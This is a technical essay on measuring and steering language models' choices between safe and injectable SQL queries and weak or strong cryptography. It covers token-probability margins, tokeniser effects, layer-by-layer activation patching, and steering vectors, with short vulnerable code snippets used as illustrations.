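| `db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", (order_id,))` | `%s` `, (` | none | No |
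| `db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s" % order_id)` | `%s` | `%` | Yes |
| `db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE status = 'open' AND id = ?", (order_id,))` | `?` `, (` | `'` | No |
| `cursor.execute("SELECT email FROM users WHERE name LIKE ?", ('%' + name + '%',))` | `?` `, (` | `'` `%` `+` | No |
| `db.execute("SELECT * FROM " + table + " WHERE id = ?", (order_id,))` | `?` `, (` | `+` | Yes |
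| `db.execute("SELECT * FROM " + TABLES[choice])` | none | `+` | No |
| `db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = {order_id}")` | none | `{` `}` | Yes, unless an earlier line turned `order_id` into an integer |
| `db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = :name", {"name": customer})` | none | `{` `}` | No |
| `db.execute(" ".join(["SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id =", order_id]))` | none | none | Yes |

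The first two lines are identical up to and including `%s`. If the margin is measured just before `%s`, a high probability for that token counts as a sign of safety, even though the model has not yet written the code that determines whether the line is safe.

The line with `LIKE` comes from one of Dubovikov's safe prompts, where it is an example of good practice for the model to imitate. The percent signs are wildcards that make the database match any name containing the user's text. The program joins them to that text and sends the result to the database separately from the command. Three of the six unsafe tokens therefore appear in a correctly parameterised call.

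The two lines that join a table name to the command show the opposite problem. Placeholders can't stand for table names, so both lines contain a plus sign, whether or not the program restricts the user's choice of table. The injectable line also has a placeholder for the order number, so it contains more of Dubovikov's safe tokens than the other line.

Whether the f-string is safe depends on code outside its line. If the program has already run `order_id = int(order_id)`, an attacker's text would have caused an error there, and only a number can reach the query.

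These lines are deliberately awkward. The lists mostly work on the many database calls that look like one of the two versions of `find_orders`. How often the awkward forms occur depends on the model, the prompt and the database library.

### Why one token seldom decides

Whether code has an injection vulnerability depends on where the data comes from and how it reaches the query. A token such as the plus sign shows only that two strings are about to be joined. The strings may come from code twenty lines earlier, and the model may not yet have written the call that sends the result to the database.

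*Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026), which describes a method for training models on the points where secure and insecure programs diverge, also observes that vulnerabilities in general rarely appear as errors in single tokens and often result from how data or control moves through a program. The method therefore relies on a language model to find the important points from the meaning of the code. Fu and colleagues describe a related difficulty with incomplete code. If a program has not yet sanitized a user's input, nobody can tell whether it is unsafe, because the next line may sanitize it.

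Mistakes in cryptography are often simpler. When a program names a hash function, `SHA1` and `SHA256` are direct alternatives. Nothing later in the program can make SHA-1 strong, and the origin of the data makes little difference. A pairwise margin between the tokens that distinguish the two names would therefore come close to measuring the security decision.

Even here, the rest of the program matters a little. SHA-1 is adequate for detecting accidental damage to a file, where nobody is trying to forge a match. CBC is better than ECB, but it is insecure if the program starts every message from the same constant value. Lu and colleagues include that mistake as a separate category, in which both the secure and the insecure program use CBC. Numbers are more ambiguous. 1024 is too short for an RSA key, but one of the tasks in CodeGuard+ uses `malloc(1024)` to reserve memory. Tokens like these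 are informative only where the program sets the algorithm, mode or key length.

Missing checks are the most difficult case, because no token in the vulnerable program is unsafe in itself. Huang and colleagues give an example in C. The program calls `malloc` to allocate memory and stores the result in `p`, which will be `NULL` if no memory is available. The secure version then checks for this with `if (p == NULL)`. The vulnerable version goes directly to `p->status = 0`, and crashes if the allocation failed. The secure version contains the same assignment a few lines later, so putting `p` in the unsafe set would penalise both versions.

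Listing only `if` and comparing its probability with that of all other tokens, as in the measure of refusal described earlier, can mislead. A model that is about to write a comment or a blank line before its check would look unsafe, and a model that is about to test something unrelated would look safe. The check must also come before the program uses the pointer. *SPLASH* (2026) avoids the need for a list of tokens by estimating how likely a reviewing model is to begin a security repair at each statement.

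### Comparing runs on the same prompt

A rough pair of lists can still be useful if the researcher only wants to know whether a change to the model shifted it towards safe code. Dubovikov used the margin this way, comparing its value on the same vulnerable prompt before and after each patch. The prompt fixes the programming language, the variable names and usually the database library, so much of the ambiguity is the same in both runs.

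The argument has a condition, which a little arithmetic makes clear. Let p_i be the probability of token i at the chosen position, and let v_i be the share of completions starting with that token that turn out vulnerable. Then

```
vulnerable share of all completions = sum of p_i × v_i over all tokens
```

A perfect safe set would contain only tokens with v_i = 0, and a perfect unsafe set only tokens with v_i = 1. In this invented example, the sets are imperfect:

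| Next token | Set | v_i | Probability before the change | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `?` | safe | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| `%s` | safe | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| `'` | unsafe | 95% | 50% | 20% |

The summed margin overstates the improvement. It rises from 0 to 1.39, which corresponds to a fall in the unsafe share from 50% to 20%. The share of completions that are actually vulnerable falls only from about 63% to 49%, because half of the completions that start with `%s` go on to use Python's percent operator.

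This works because each v_i stayed the same. Suppose the change to the model also made it more likely to use the percent operator, so that 80% of the completions starting with `%s` were vulnerable. The margin would still rise to 1.39, but the vulnerable share would rise from 63% to 67%. The v_i are more likely to shift when the change stays active while the model writes the rest of the query, since it can then affect later tokens too.

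Checking each token's log-probability separately, as Heimersheim and Nanda advise, would reveal part of the problem. In the example, it would show that the whole gain came from `%s`, the one safe token that often leads to vulnerable code. A researcher could also estimate v_i directly by forcing the model to start with a given token, sampling completions and testing them. This brings back much of the sampling and testing that the margin was meant to avoid, but a few dozen samples per token would be enough to reveal a badly misplaced one.

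Comparisons between different prompts or models are less reliable, because v_i can differ from the start. One model may nearly always write `%s` as a parameter placeholder for a PostgreSQL library, while another nearly always fills it in with the percent operator. Both could give `%s` the same probability and have the same margin, although the first would write mostly safe queries and the second mostly injectable ones.

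## Where in the completion the probabilities are read

A margin compares the probabilities a model gives to two sets of tokens at one position in the text. The same model and token sets can give a margin with the opposite sign a few tokens earlier or later, so the choice of position matters as much as the choice of tokens.

Two prompts from *A Steering Vector for SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Phi-1.5* show the difference. The first is a list of database calls that all use placeholders, and its last line breaks off in the middle of a query:

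```python
cursor.execute("SELECT id FROM users WHERE email =
```

A value has to come next, and it could begin with a question mark or an apostrophe. This is a good position to measure a margin because both continuations are plausible and usually lead to different programs.

The second prompt gives an insecure function as an example, asks for another in a comment, and ends with the new function's first line:

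```python
def search_for_customer_insecure(name_query):
```

Python programmers nearly always start a new line after the colon, so a line break should take almost all the probability and every token on Dubovikov's lists should be improbable. Suppose the apostrophe has a probability of 0.00001 and the question mark 0.000001. The pairwise margin of −2.30 is then no evidence that the model will write an injectable query, even though it looks like a clear leaning towards vulnerable code. An apostrophe straight after the colon would most likely open a written description of the function, which has nothing to do with SQL. The model may well be about to write an injectable query anyway, since the prompt strongly encourages one.

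The best place to read the probabilities is the decision point, the position where the safe and vulnerable versions first diverge. With the second prompt, the model has to write several tokens before it reaches that point.

When a model writes two completions freely, they often differ before the decision point too. In one of Dubovikov's tests, Phi-1.5 completed a C# function twice, the second time with altered activations. The first completion selected from a table called `employees` and concatenated the department name into the query. The second selected from `Employee` and used a placeholder for the department name. The texts diverge at the table name, which doesn't affect security, so a researcher comparing them has to find the first difference that affects how the input reaches the query.

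### Several routes to a vulnerable query

A model can usually write a vulnerable query in more than one way, and each way may have its own decision point. The chance of a vulnerable completion is a sum over all of them:

```
P(vulnerable) = sum over decision points d of P(reaching d) × P(unsafe choice at d)
```

The formula assumes that the choice at d determines whether the code is vulnerable, and that each completion passes through at most one of the points in the sum.

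Suppose a model is about to write a query in Python. It opens the query as an f-string 60% of the time, and then inserts the user's variable directly into the text 95% of the time. Otherwise it opens a plain string, and then joins the variable to it 30% of the time. In all other cases it uses a placeholder. The total is

```
0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.57 + 0.12 = 0.69
```

so 69% of the completions are vulnerable. The margin depends heavily on where the researcher reads it:

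| Position | Completions that reach it | Unsafe choice | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the string, counting an f-string as unsafe | 100% | 60% | −0.41 |
| Inside the f-string | 60% | 95% | −2.94 |
| Inside the plain string | 40% | 30% | +0.85 |

The margin inside the plain string favors safe code and is accurate there, but most completions never reach that position. Greedy decoding would produce a vulnerable program every time, because the model is more likely to open with an f-string and then more likely to insert the variable into it.

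Dubovikov's first prompt has this limitation because it already contains the opening quotation mark, with no `f` before it, so the model can't choose an f-string. A model could have a margin that favors safe code on that prompt and still write injectable f-strings whenever it writes the opening quotation mark itself.

The same problem affects comparisons before and after a change to the model. If the change cut the share of f-strings from 60% to 20%, the vulnerable share would fall from 69% to 43%, but the margin inside the plain string would stay at +0.85. If the change instead halved the rate of joining inside the plain string, that margin would roughly double to +1.73, while the vulnerable share would fall only to 63%.

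A researcher can deal with this by combining sampling with reading probabilities. The model writes freely until it reaches a decision point, the software records the probability of the unsafe choice there, and the average over many samples estimates the share of programs that are vulnerable. In the example, this takes slightly less than half as many samples as counting vulnerable programs would for the same precision, and each sample can stop early. Recognising a decision point automatically is easy when the query is a single string inside a call to `execute`, but much harder when the program assembles the query over several lines.

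### Matching the listed tokens to the text

A choice between two characters may involve different tokens from the ones on a researcher's list, because of how the tokeniser divides the text. Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), who trained Phi-1.5, report in *Textbooks Are All You Need II* that it uses the tokeniser of CodeGen. Hugging Face, a company that distributes software for running open models, explains in its code for that tokeniser that spaces are part of the tokens, so the same word has one encoding after a space and another without it. *Natural Language-Guided Programming* (2021) gives an example from GPT-2, whose tokeniser treats spaces in the same way. With `␣` standing for a space, the line `b = np.zeros(10)` becomes nine tokens:

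```
b   ␣=   ␣np   .   zer   os   (   10   )
```

GPT-2's tokeniser first splits the text into chunks of only letters, only digits or only other symbols, and a chunk usually includes any single space before it. The tokeniser then merges characters within each chunk, using a list of merges learned from data, so a chunk can become one token or several. A commented version of the code on Hugging Face gives the splitting rule. *Phi2Tokenizer.cs*, Microsoft's code for the tokeniser of the later model Phi-2, defines that tokeniser as a kind of CodeGen tokeniser and also splits the text by a pattern before merging.

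The table applies GPT-2's rule to four ways of completing a query that so far ends in `WHERE id =`. The variable `uid` holds text from a user.

| Continuation | Chunks | Injectable? |
|---|---|---|
| ` ?", (uid,))` | `␣?",` `␣(` `uid` `,))` | No |
| ` %s", (uid,))` | `␣%` `s` `",` `␣(` `uid` `,))` | No |
| ` %s" % uid)` | `␣%` `s` `"` `␣%` `␣uid` `)` | Yes |
| ` '" + uid + "'")` | `␣'"` `␣+` `␣uid` `␣+` `␣"'")` | Yes |

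Phi-1.5's tokeniser splits `%s` into two tokens because no merge can join a symbol to a letter. The tokens that CodeGen added to the vocabulary don't change this, since all 38 are runs of spaces or tabs in a copy of Phi-1.5's tokeniser files that the user Agon H uploaded. The tokeniser also splits `, (` into a comma and a parenthesis with a leading space, so the question mark is the only one of the three entries in Dubovikov's safe set that can be a single token.

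The post gives no rule for entries that split into several tokens. If the code used the first token of each, the percent sign would be in both sets. In the mean version of the margin, its log-probability would be weighted by one third in the safe average and one sixth in the unsafe average. Making the percent sign more likely would raise the margin, although Dubovikov listed it as a sign of vulnerable code. In the summed version, a token in both sets moves the margin towards zero. If the question mark had a probability of 0.3, the apostrophe 0.05 and the percent sign 0.4, the margin would be +1.79 without the percent sign and +0.44 with it in both sets.

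The correct probability of `%s` is the probability of the percent sign multiplied by the probability of `s` after it. If these are 10% and 90%, then `%s` has a probability of 9%, and the remaining 1% is the probability of a percent sign followed by something else. Computing the probability of `s` takes a second forward pass, with the percent sign added to the prompt.

The second and third rows of the table both begin with `%s`, so their decision point comes only at the end of the string. Their characters first differ just after the closing quotation mark, where one has a comma and the other a space. Their tokens may differ at the quotation mark itself if the vocabulary has a single token for `",`. The model then chooses between that token and a bare quotation mark, and neither is on Dubovikov's lists.

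The leading spaces matter in the first and last rows because the natural next token after the equals sign is a question mark or an apostrophe with the space before it, possibly merged with the symbols that follow. The bare `?` and `'` would fit only code written without the space, so a margin computed from them could miss most of the probability of both choices.

A simple remedy is to search the vocabulary for every token that begins with a question mark or an apostrophe, with or without a leading space. Only one token can come next, so the probabilities of these variants can be added, and the summed version of the margin can include them all. The mean version is unsuitable here because most of the variants are improbable in any given context.

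Printed completions don't reliably show which variant a model used. Dubovikov's altered completion in C# contains `Department =?` and `LIKE?`, with no space before either question mark. The tokeniser settings in Agon H's copy turn on an option that deletes spaces before some punctuation when the software converts tokens back into text. That option probably removed the spaces, so the researcher should record the tokens themselves.

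### Prompts that end inside a token

A prompt can also stop in the middle of what would normally be a single token. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) gives the example "Hello Worl". A human reader expects a "d" next, but if the vocabulary has a token for "World", a model trained only on the tokeniser's normal output gives "d" a low probability. The tokeniser would have used the "World" token for the full word, so the model learns that a separate "Worl" token is followed by something else.

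Code is especially prone to this problem because its punctuation often comes in clusters. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 snippets in each of six programming languages. With the tokeniser of Qwen 3, a family of open models, 68% of the punctuation characters in Python and 53% in PHP were followed by more of the same token, so a prompt ending there would cut the token in two. The tokeniser of Google's Gemma merges punctuation less often, and the figure for Python was 25%.

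They then measured the damage with a copying task that should be trivial. Each model received a short program, an instruction to repeat it, and the beginning of the repetition, which stopped either inside a token or at the boundary just before it. Qwen3-32B continued correctly in 88.5% of cases from the boundary but only 5.1% from inside the token. Stopping inside the token lowered the log-probability of the correct next token by 7.53 on average, which is a factor of about 1,900 in probability. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, possibly because they had learned more thoroughly how the tokeniser usually splits text.

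A shift of that size could reverse almost any margin if it affected only one of the two sets. For example, suppose the vocabulary has a token for `",` and the model is writing a query that ends in `WHERE id = %s`. It closes the string with `",` 95% of the time, which leads to safe code, and with a bare quotation mark followed by the percent operator the other 5%. The margin between `",` and the bare quotation mark is then +2.94. If the prompt already includes the bare quotation mark, the model can no longer use the `",` token. It should therefore give the percent operator nearly all the probability, which would make the margin strongly negative.

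A space at the end of a prompt causes similar trouble. If the prompt ends `WHERE id = `, the final space becomes its own token, and the variants of the question mark and apostrophe that begin with a space no longer fit. Both sets of tokens lose probability, so part of the effect cancels in the margin, but they may not lose it in equal proportion. In `find_orders`, the right place to read the probabilities is immediately after the equals sign.

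Xu and colleagues tested two remedies applied during generation. Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and allows only continuations that begin with the removed text. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on code from 5.1% to 94.1%. ByteSampler, which considers every sequence of tokens that could cover the end of the prompt, raised it to 100% and needed about one extra forward pass on average. For a margin, the researcher can solve the problem with less computation by tokenising the complete safe and vulnerable programs, finding the last token they share before the decision point, and ending the prompt there.

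### How much an early reading can predict

Reading the probabilities at the end of an ordinary prompt works only if the next token is related to whether the model later writes secure or vulnerable code. The advantage of reading them there is that the model doesn't have to write anything first.

Researchers ran into this problem early with multiple-choice questions, where they commonly compared the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" as the first token of the answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) checked the choice this method gives against the answers that models wrote out in full. On survey questions about public issues, the two disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and the figure fell to 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The models often began with a word such as "Sure" or declined to answer,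 so the first token was often not one of the letters. These models are now old, but the same difficulty arises when a chat model introduces its code with a sentence of explanation. The first token then belongs to the explanation, so a margin for SQL has to be read inside the code.

Even when the first token belongs to the answer, its probability can be a poor predictor of whether the answer is correct. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) ranked the possible first tokens of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to school mathematics problems. The most likely token had an average probability of 65.3%, and the twentieth had 0.0013%. When forced to begin with the most likely token and then left to finish normally, the model solved 87.7% of the problems. When forced to begin with the twentieth, it solved 85.4%. Most of these tokens were openers such as "First" or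 "Let", which barely constrain the rest of the answer.

A researcher would use the same procedure to estimate v_i, the share of completions starting with token i that turn out vulnerable. If every token had the same v_i, the probabilities at that position would contain no information about the vulnerable share, however the safe and unsafe sets were chosen. The line break after a function signature is similarly uninformative, since safe and vulnerable functions both begin with one. An `f` before a quotation mark is more informative because it makes one way of inserting the variable much more likely.

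Kim and No's result may apply less to models like Phi-1.5. They tested two versions of Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. In the version trained to follow instructions, accuracy was nearly the same whichever token came first. In the base version, which had no such training, accuracy fell as the first token became less likely. Li and colleagues released Phi-1.5 without instruction training, so its early probabilities could be more informative than those of a chat model. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with security as the outcome.

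A model's internal activations at the end of a prompt contain some information about security. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made small changes to programming prompts, such as replacing one character or one token, and had three open code models write a program for each version. Some of these changes had large effects. For example, when they changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in one prompt, DeepSeek-Coder left out the check that stops a malicious archive from writing files outside its folder.

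They then trained small classifiers on the activations at the prompt's last token to predict whether the program would both work and be secure. They measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random program that passed than to a random one that failed. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Weakness | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Input handling, nine kinds | 0.753 |
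| of which command injection | 0.830 |
| of which SQL injection | 0.780 |
| of which XPath injection | 0.640 |
| Insecure settings, nine kinds | 0.674 |
| of which weak encryption with AES | 0.761 |
| of which weak DSA keys | 0.584 |

The first group covers programs that pass untrusted input to something sensitive, such as a database or a file path. In the second, the fix usually changes one value, such as an algorithm or a key size. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the overall structure of a function, including whether it has an added check, is determined before the model starts to write, while a single value is determined only when the model reaches the position where it appears. If so, a reading at the end of the prompt would miss many of the choices that a token margin measures best, such as SHA-1 or SHA-256.

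The explanation fits some individual results better than others. A secure program using AES needs several new statements, which may be why the AES weakness was easier to predict than the rest of its group. Sternfeld and colleagues attribute the low score for XPath, a language for querying XML documents, to a repair that changes only the query string and its arguments. But the usual repair for SQL injection also changes only those, and SQL injection scored 0.780.

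Even that score only weakly supports reading a token margin at the end of a prompt. The classifiers could use any pattern in thousands of activations, whereas a margin uses the probabilities of a few listed tokens. Sternfeld and colleagues also trained each classifier on variations of the prompts for one weakness in one language, so it did not have to generalise to unfamiliar tasks. They counted a program as a failure if it failed its functional tests, even if it had no vulnerability. The classifiers were about as good at predicting whether a program worked at all, so some of their success may have had little to do with security.

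Sternfeld and colleagues propose training classifiers on activations from later positions, while the model is writing. If their explanation is right, predictions for the insecure settings should improve markedly as the model gets closer to writing the setting's value, while those for input handling should stay about the same.

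## Using the margin to find and steer the layers involved

A token margin can also help researchers look for the parts of a model that influence how it writes a query. A transformer passes the vector at each position through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. If changing the vector after a layer raises the margin sharply, that layer may be a good place to intervene. In *A Steering Vector for SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Phi-1.5*, Dubovikov first changed the model's activations one layer at a time and measured the margin, then altered the layers with the largest effects to try to make the model write safer code.

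### Patching Phi-1.5 layer by layer

Dubovikov wrote some prompts by hand and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produce more of the same kinds. Each pair had a safe prompt that encouraged parameterised queries and a vulnerable one that encouraged injectable queries. Some prompts gave examples to imitate, some gave a function's signature and description, and some broke off in the middle of a query. Phi-1.5 completed them all, another language model judged the completions, and Dubovikov discarded the prompts that had not produced the intended kind of code, leaving 22 pairs.

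The patching experiment used the first eight pairs. For each pair and each layer, Dubovikov followed these steps:

1. Run the safe prompt and save the residual stream at the last position of the prompt.
2. Run the vulnerable prompt and calculate the margin.
3. Run the vulnerable prompt again, but replace its vector at the last position with the saved one, then calculate the margin again.

The gain for layer ℓ is the difference between the two margins, averaged over the eight pairs:

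```
gain(ℓ) = margin(vulnerable prompt, patched at layer ℓ) − margin(vulnerable prompt)
```

Phi-1.5 has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. The gain was largest at layers 21 to 23, and Dubovikov concluded that the last layers have much more influence than the others on whether the output is safe.

### Why the last layers score highest

Part of this result follows from how a transformer works. After layer 23, positions exchange no more information. The model normalises the vector at the last position and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits of the next token. Two runs with the same vector at that point must therefore give every token the same probability. Patching the output of layer 23 turns the vulnerable run's probabilities into exactly those of the safe run, so

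```
gain(23) = margin(safe prompt) − margin(vulnerable prompt)
```

This equation holds for any two prompts and any two sets of tokens. Patching the last layer would still reproduce the safe run's margin exactly if the tokens were "cat" and "dog" instead of the question mark and the apostrophe.

At the other end of the stack, before the first layer, the vector at the last position represents only the last token. If both prompts end in the same token, copying that vector changes nothing and the gain is zero. When the patch is made between the two ends, each remaining layer can undo some of it by bringing in information from the earlier text, which still belongs to the vulnerable prompt. This can happen in 18 layers after a patch at layer 5, but in only two after a patch at layer 21. The gain will therefore usually be high near the last layer, though it doesn't have to rise at every layer.

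The informative part of the curve is therefore the depth at which it rises. In this invented example, two models have a margin of +2 on the safe prompt and −3 on the vulnerable one:

| Patched layer | Gain in model A | Gain in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 18 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
| 23 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Layer 23 has the largest gain in both models. But in model A, most of the information that separates the two prompts has reached the last position by layer 12, and later layers add little. In model B, this information arrives, or starts to matter, only near the last layer.

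Dubovikov's description of the results suggests a curve more like model B's. This could be because of how Phi-1.5 handles SQL, but it could also come from the prompts. Of the two printed prompts, only the safe one stops inside a query. If the eight pairs differ in the same way, a late patch mainly makes the model continue as if it were inside a query. The margin would then change a great deal even if the model had no tendency towards either kind of query.

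Several controls would separate these explanations. The simplest gives both prompts the same last line, such as one ending in `WHERE email =`, and varies only the examples above it. *From Observation to Explanation* (Rahman, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that changed the context in a similar way for two small code models. The experiment looked at which name a model uses for a library, such as `cv2` or `opencv`. Substituting the context shifted the model's prediction even though both names referred to the same library.

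A researcher could also repeat the procedure with prompts that differ in a harmless detail, such as a table name, and measure the margin between the two names. If the gain rose at the same depth, the original curve would be little evidence of anything specific to SQL injection.

It would also help to patch only what each layer adds and leave the rest of the vector in place, which would come closer to measuring that layer's influence. The vector after layer 23 contains the contributions of all the layers before it, so Dubovikov's method attributes their effects to layer 23 along with its own.

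Finally, the researcher could patch earlier positions, such as the placeholders in the example queries. After the last layer, patching any position except the final one has no effect on the next token, because no layers remain to move the information to the final position. A map of the gain by layer and position would therefore show where the relevant information starts and roughly at which layer it moves to the end of the prompt.

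### Steering at layer 23

Dubovikov next tried to change the code that Phi-1.5 writes. The method was activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it generates text. The vector for each layer was the mean activation on the safe prompts minus the mean on the vulnerable prompts, both taken at the last position:

```
v = mean(h over safe prompts) − mean(h over vulnerable prompts)
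h → h + α × v
```

Here h is the residual stream after the chosen layer and α is the strength. The post describes the second step as multiplying the layer's output by the vector, but says it follows earlier work on GPT-2, which adds the vector. Dubovikov settled on a strength of about 1 and found layer 23 easier to control than the layers before it.

The test used 18 unfinished functions in several programming languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each completion was open to SQL injection, with instructions to ignore syntax errors. The share of safe completions rose from 0.33 without steering to 0.83 with steering at layer 23. Dubovikov checked the layer-23 outputs by hand.

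With one completion per prompt, those rates correspond to 6 and 15 safe completions out of 18. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are 16% to 56% and 61% to 94%. Steering very probably had an effect on prompts like these, but 18 prompts are too few to say how large it was.

The prompts also varied in how much choice they left the model. One that Dubovikov calls neutral stops inside a call to `connection.prepareStatement`, the standard way to start a parameterised query in Java. Another, the Python function `debug_raw_query`, takes a table name and some user input, and the prompt stops just after opening an f-string. Since a placeholder can't stand for a table name, almost any useful completion of that function would be injectable.

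A completion can also pass the test without working, because a function that never uses its input is immune to injection, and a judge looking only for injection should call it safe. The steered version of the C# function mentioned earlier has a placeholder for the department name, but nothing in the printed text passes that name to the query. The output stops partway through a later line, so the model might have passed it after that. Dubovikov did not measure whether the completed functions worked, and suggests testing the steered model on HumanEval as a next step.

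At a strength of 2, the same query degenerates into a long series of repeated `AND?` conditions. This suggests that the vector works largely by making question marks more likely. Some arithmetic shows why steering at the last layer would tend to do this.

### A fixed push on each token

After layer 23, only the normalisation and the fixed output matrix remain. Let w_i be the row of the matrix for token i, with the fixed weights of the normalisation included, and let s be the number by which the normalisation divides the vector. If adding the steering vector doesn't change s much, then

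```
change in the logit of token i ≈ (α / s) × (w_i · v)
change in the ?-against-' margin ≈ (α / s) × (w_? − w_') · v
```

Only s depends on the text, so the steering vector raises and lowers the same tokens at every position, in almost the same proportions, whether the model is writing a query or a comment. The effect is close to adding a fixed list of token scores to the model's logits, as Huang and colleagues did, except that here the scores come from the average difference between two groups of prompts.

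Raising the margin by a fixed amount changes the probabilities most when the two tokens are about equally likely. Suppose steering raises the question mark's margin over the apostrophe by 3. If the margin was −1, it becomes +2, and the question mark's share of the pair's combined probability rises from 27% to 88%. If the margin was −8, it becomes −5, and the apostrophe still has more than 99% of the combined probability.

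This offers a simple explanation for two checks in Dubovikov's post. Steering didn't spoil a function that calculates factorials, and it didn't change a function that greets a user with `"Hello, {}!".format(name)`, even though `format` and the braces are in the unsafe set and Dubovikov tried strengths of both 1 and −1. The model may have been too certain of those tokens for the push to make a difference. The checks show that the push was moderate, but they would have come out the same whether or not the vector had anything to do with databases.

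Reversing the vector did make one query injectable. Without steering, Phi-1.5 completed a function called `get_user_safe` with a placeholder and passed the name separately. At a strength of −1, it wrote `name='{}'` and filled in the name with `format`, even though the function's name implied safety and its description asked for query parameters. The vector is therefore somewhat related to the choice between safe and injectable queries, at least on this prompt.

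Dubovikov used the margin to choose the layers, then stopped measuring it, and does not report whether it predicted any of the judge's decisions. The steering test doesn't confirm the choice of layers, because Dubovikov extracted vectors only from layers 20 to 23 and gives results only for layers 21 to 23. A vector from an untested layer, such as layer 12, might have worked as well or better.

### Other evidence for the final layer

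A larger project by Sandoval and colleagues, *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs* (April 2026), also points to the end of the network. They reported that models which write vulnerable code can often identify and explain the same vulnerability when asked directly. After looking inside five models from three families, they concluded that information about security is present from the earliest layers but doesn't affect the output until the final layer, where it competes with the demands of producing code in the expected format. Adding a separate steering vector for each of six types of vulnerability reduced insecure code by 74% in the best case.

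In *The Format-Reliability Gap*, a blog post about the work, Sandoval (2026) is more cautious about how far the finding extends. The post lists as open questions whether the single-layer explanation holds across architectures and model sizes, and whether vectors for several vulnerabilities would interfere with each other.

Evidence that something appears only at the final layer depends on how researchers look for it. One common method is the logit lens, which Rahman describes as projecting the residual stream at each layer onto the vocabulary. It calculates next-token probabilities from the vector after, say, layer 15, as if that were the last layer. In a C program, a researcher could compare, layer by layer, the probability of `snprintf`, which limits how many characters it writes to memory, with that of the riskier `sprintf`.

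The logit lens can give `snprintf` a low probability at layer 15 even if the vector there already contains the choice, because later layers may still have to convert that choice into a particular token. Training rewards the model only for its probabilities after the last layer, so the earlier vectors don't have to make sense when read through the lens. The lens therefore tends to detect a decision late, much as patching the last position tends to favour late layers.

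### Evidence for the middle layers

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, found the opposite pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. They showed the model a secure and an insecure version of the same program, labelled (A) and (B), and asked it to choose one. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations when the answer was the secure program's letter and when it was the insecure program's. They added or subtracted this vector at each layer in turn and counted how often the choice changed. Steering had a strong effect at layers 13 to 15 and almost none at early and late layers.

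The design of this test makes it hard for steering at late layers to work. Adding a vector after the last layer shifts the logit of "A" relative to "B" by about the same amount on every prompt. Wendlinger and colleagues shuffled the programs, making the secure one (A) about half the time, so a shift towards "A" would help on those prompts and hurt on the rest. Shuffling also makes the two letters largely cancel out when the vector is averaged, so a late vector should barely favour either one. A vector added at layer 14 can be more effective, because the remaining layers can still compute which letter belongs to the secure program.

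Dubovikov's test has the opposite bias. It counts a question mark as safe and an apostrophe as unsafe on every prompt, so a fixed push on those two tokens always moves the margin in the intended direction. This difference in measurement could cause much of the disagreement about layers even if both experiments had used the same model. The experiments also differed in other ways. Phi-1.5 is much smaller, and Dubovikov's vector concerned only SQL injection, while Wendlinger and colleagues combined many kinds of vulnerability.

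The choice between (A) and (B) also tests recognition of secure code, which Sandoval and colleagues say models are already good at. A signal in the middle layers might influence that choice but have little effect on the code a model writes. Wendlinger and colleagues also tested the code that models wrote, using CodeGuard+. They steered most models at layer 12 or 13 and StarCoder2 at layer 15, applying the vector to every token of the prompt and the completion.

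In five of the six models, the secure share of working programs rose by between 3.5 and 5.4 percentage points. In Llama 3.1, the model used to illustrate the effect of each layer, it went from 61.5% to 61.9%, well within the margin of error. Steering that model towards insecure code had the larger effect in the choice test, but lowered the secure share of working programs by only one point. The choice test was therefore a poor guide to how steering would affect the code Llama 3.1 wrote. The gains in the other models suggest that the middle layers can influence written code. They don't contradict Sandoval and colleagues outright, since an added vector can be stronger than any signal the model produces by itself.

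Two other projects also chose middle layers in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Work | How the layer was chosen | Layers chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Wendlinger and colleagues | Effect of steering on the choice between two finished programs | 12 or 13 in most models |
| Yan and Yao | Accuracy of a classifier that separates safe from vulnerable code | 9 to 11 for four weaknesses, the last layer for one |
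| Lu and colleagues | Accuracy of a similar classifier on unfamiliar languages and mistakes | 14 |

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, steered one layer for each of five weaknesses in Python. For cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script ends up in a web page, steering layer 10 cut the vulnerability rate from 54.9% to 23.5%, but the share of programs that a language model judged correct also fell, from 90.2% to 74.5%. For code injection, steering layer 9 changed nothing. They steered the last layer for only one weakness, failure to check a website's certificate, and the vulnerability rate fell from 5.9% to 2.0%. With 51 test questions, that is a drop from three vulnerable programs to one, which is too small to be evidence for steering late layers.

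Lu and colleagues steered five models away from cryptography mistakes, using one vector per model. The share of programs that avoided the targeted mistake rose by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points. Steering in the middle of the network worked, although adding a fixed vector at the last layer should work best for decisions such as choosing between SHA-1 and SHA-256.

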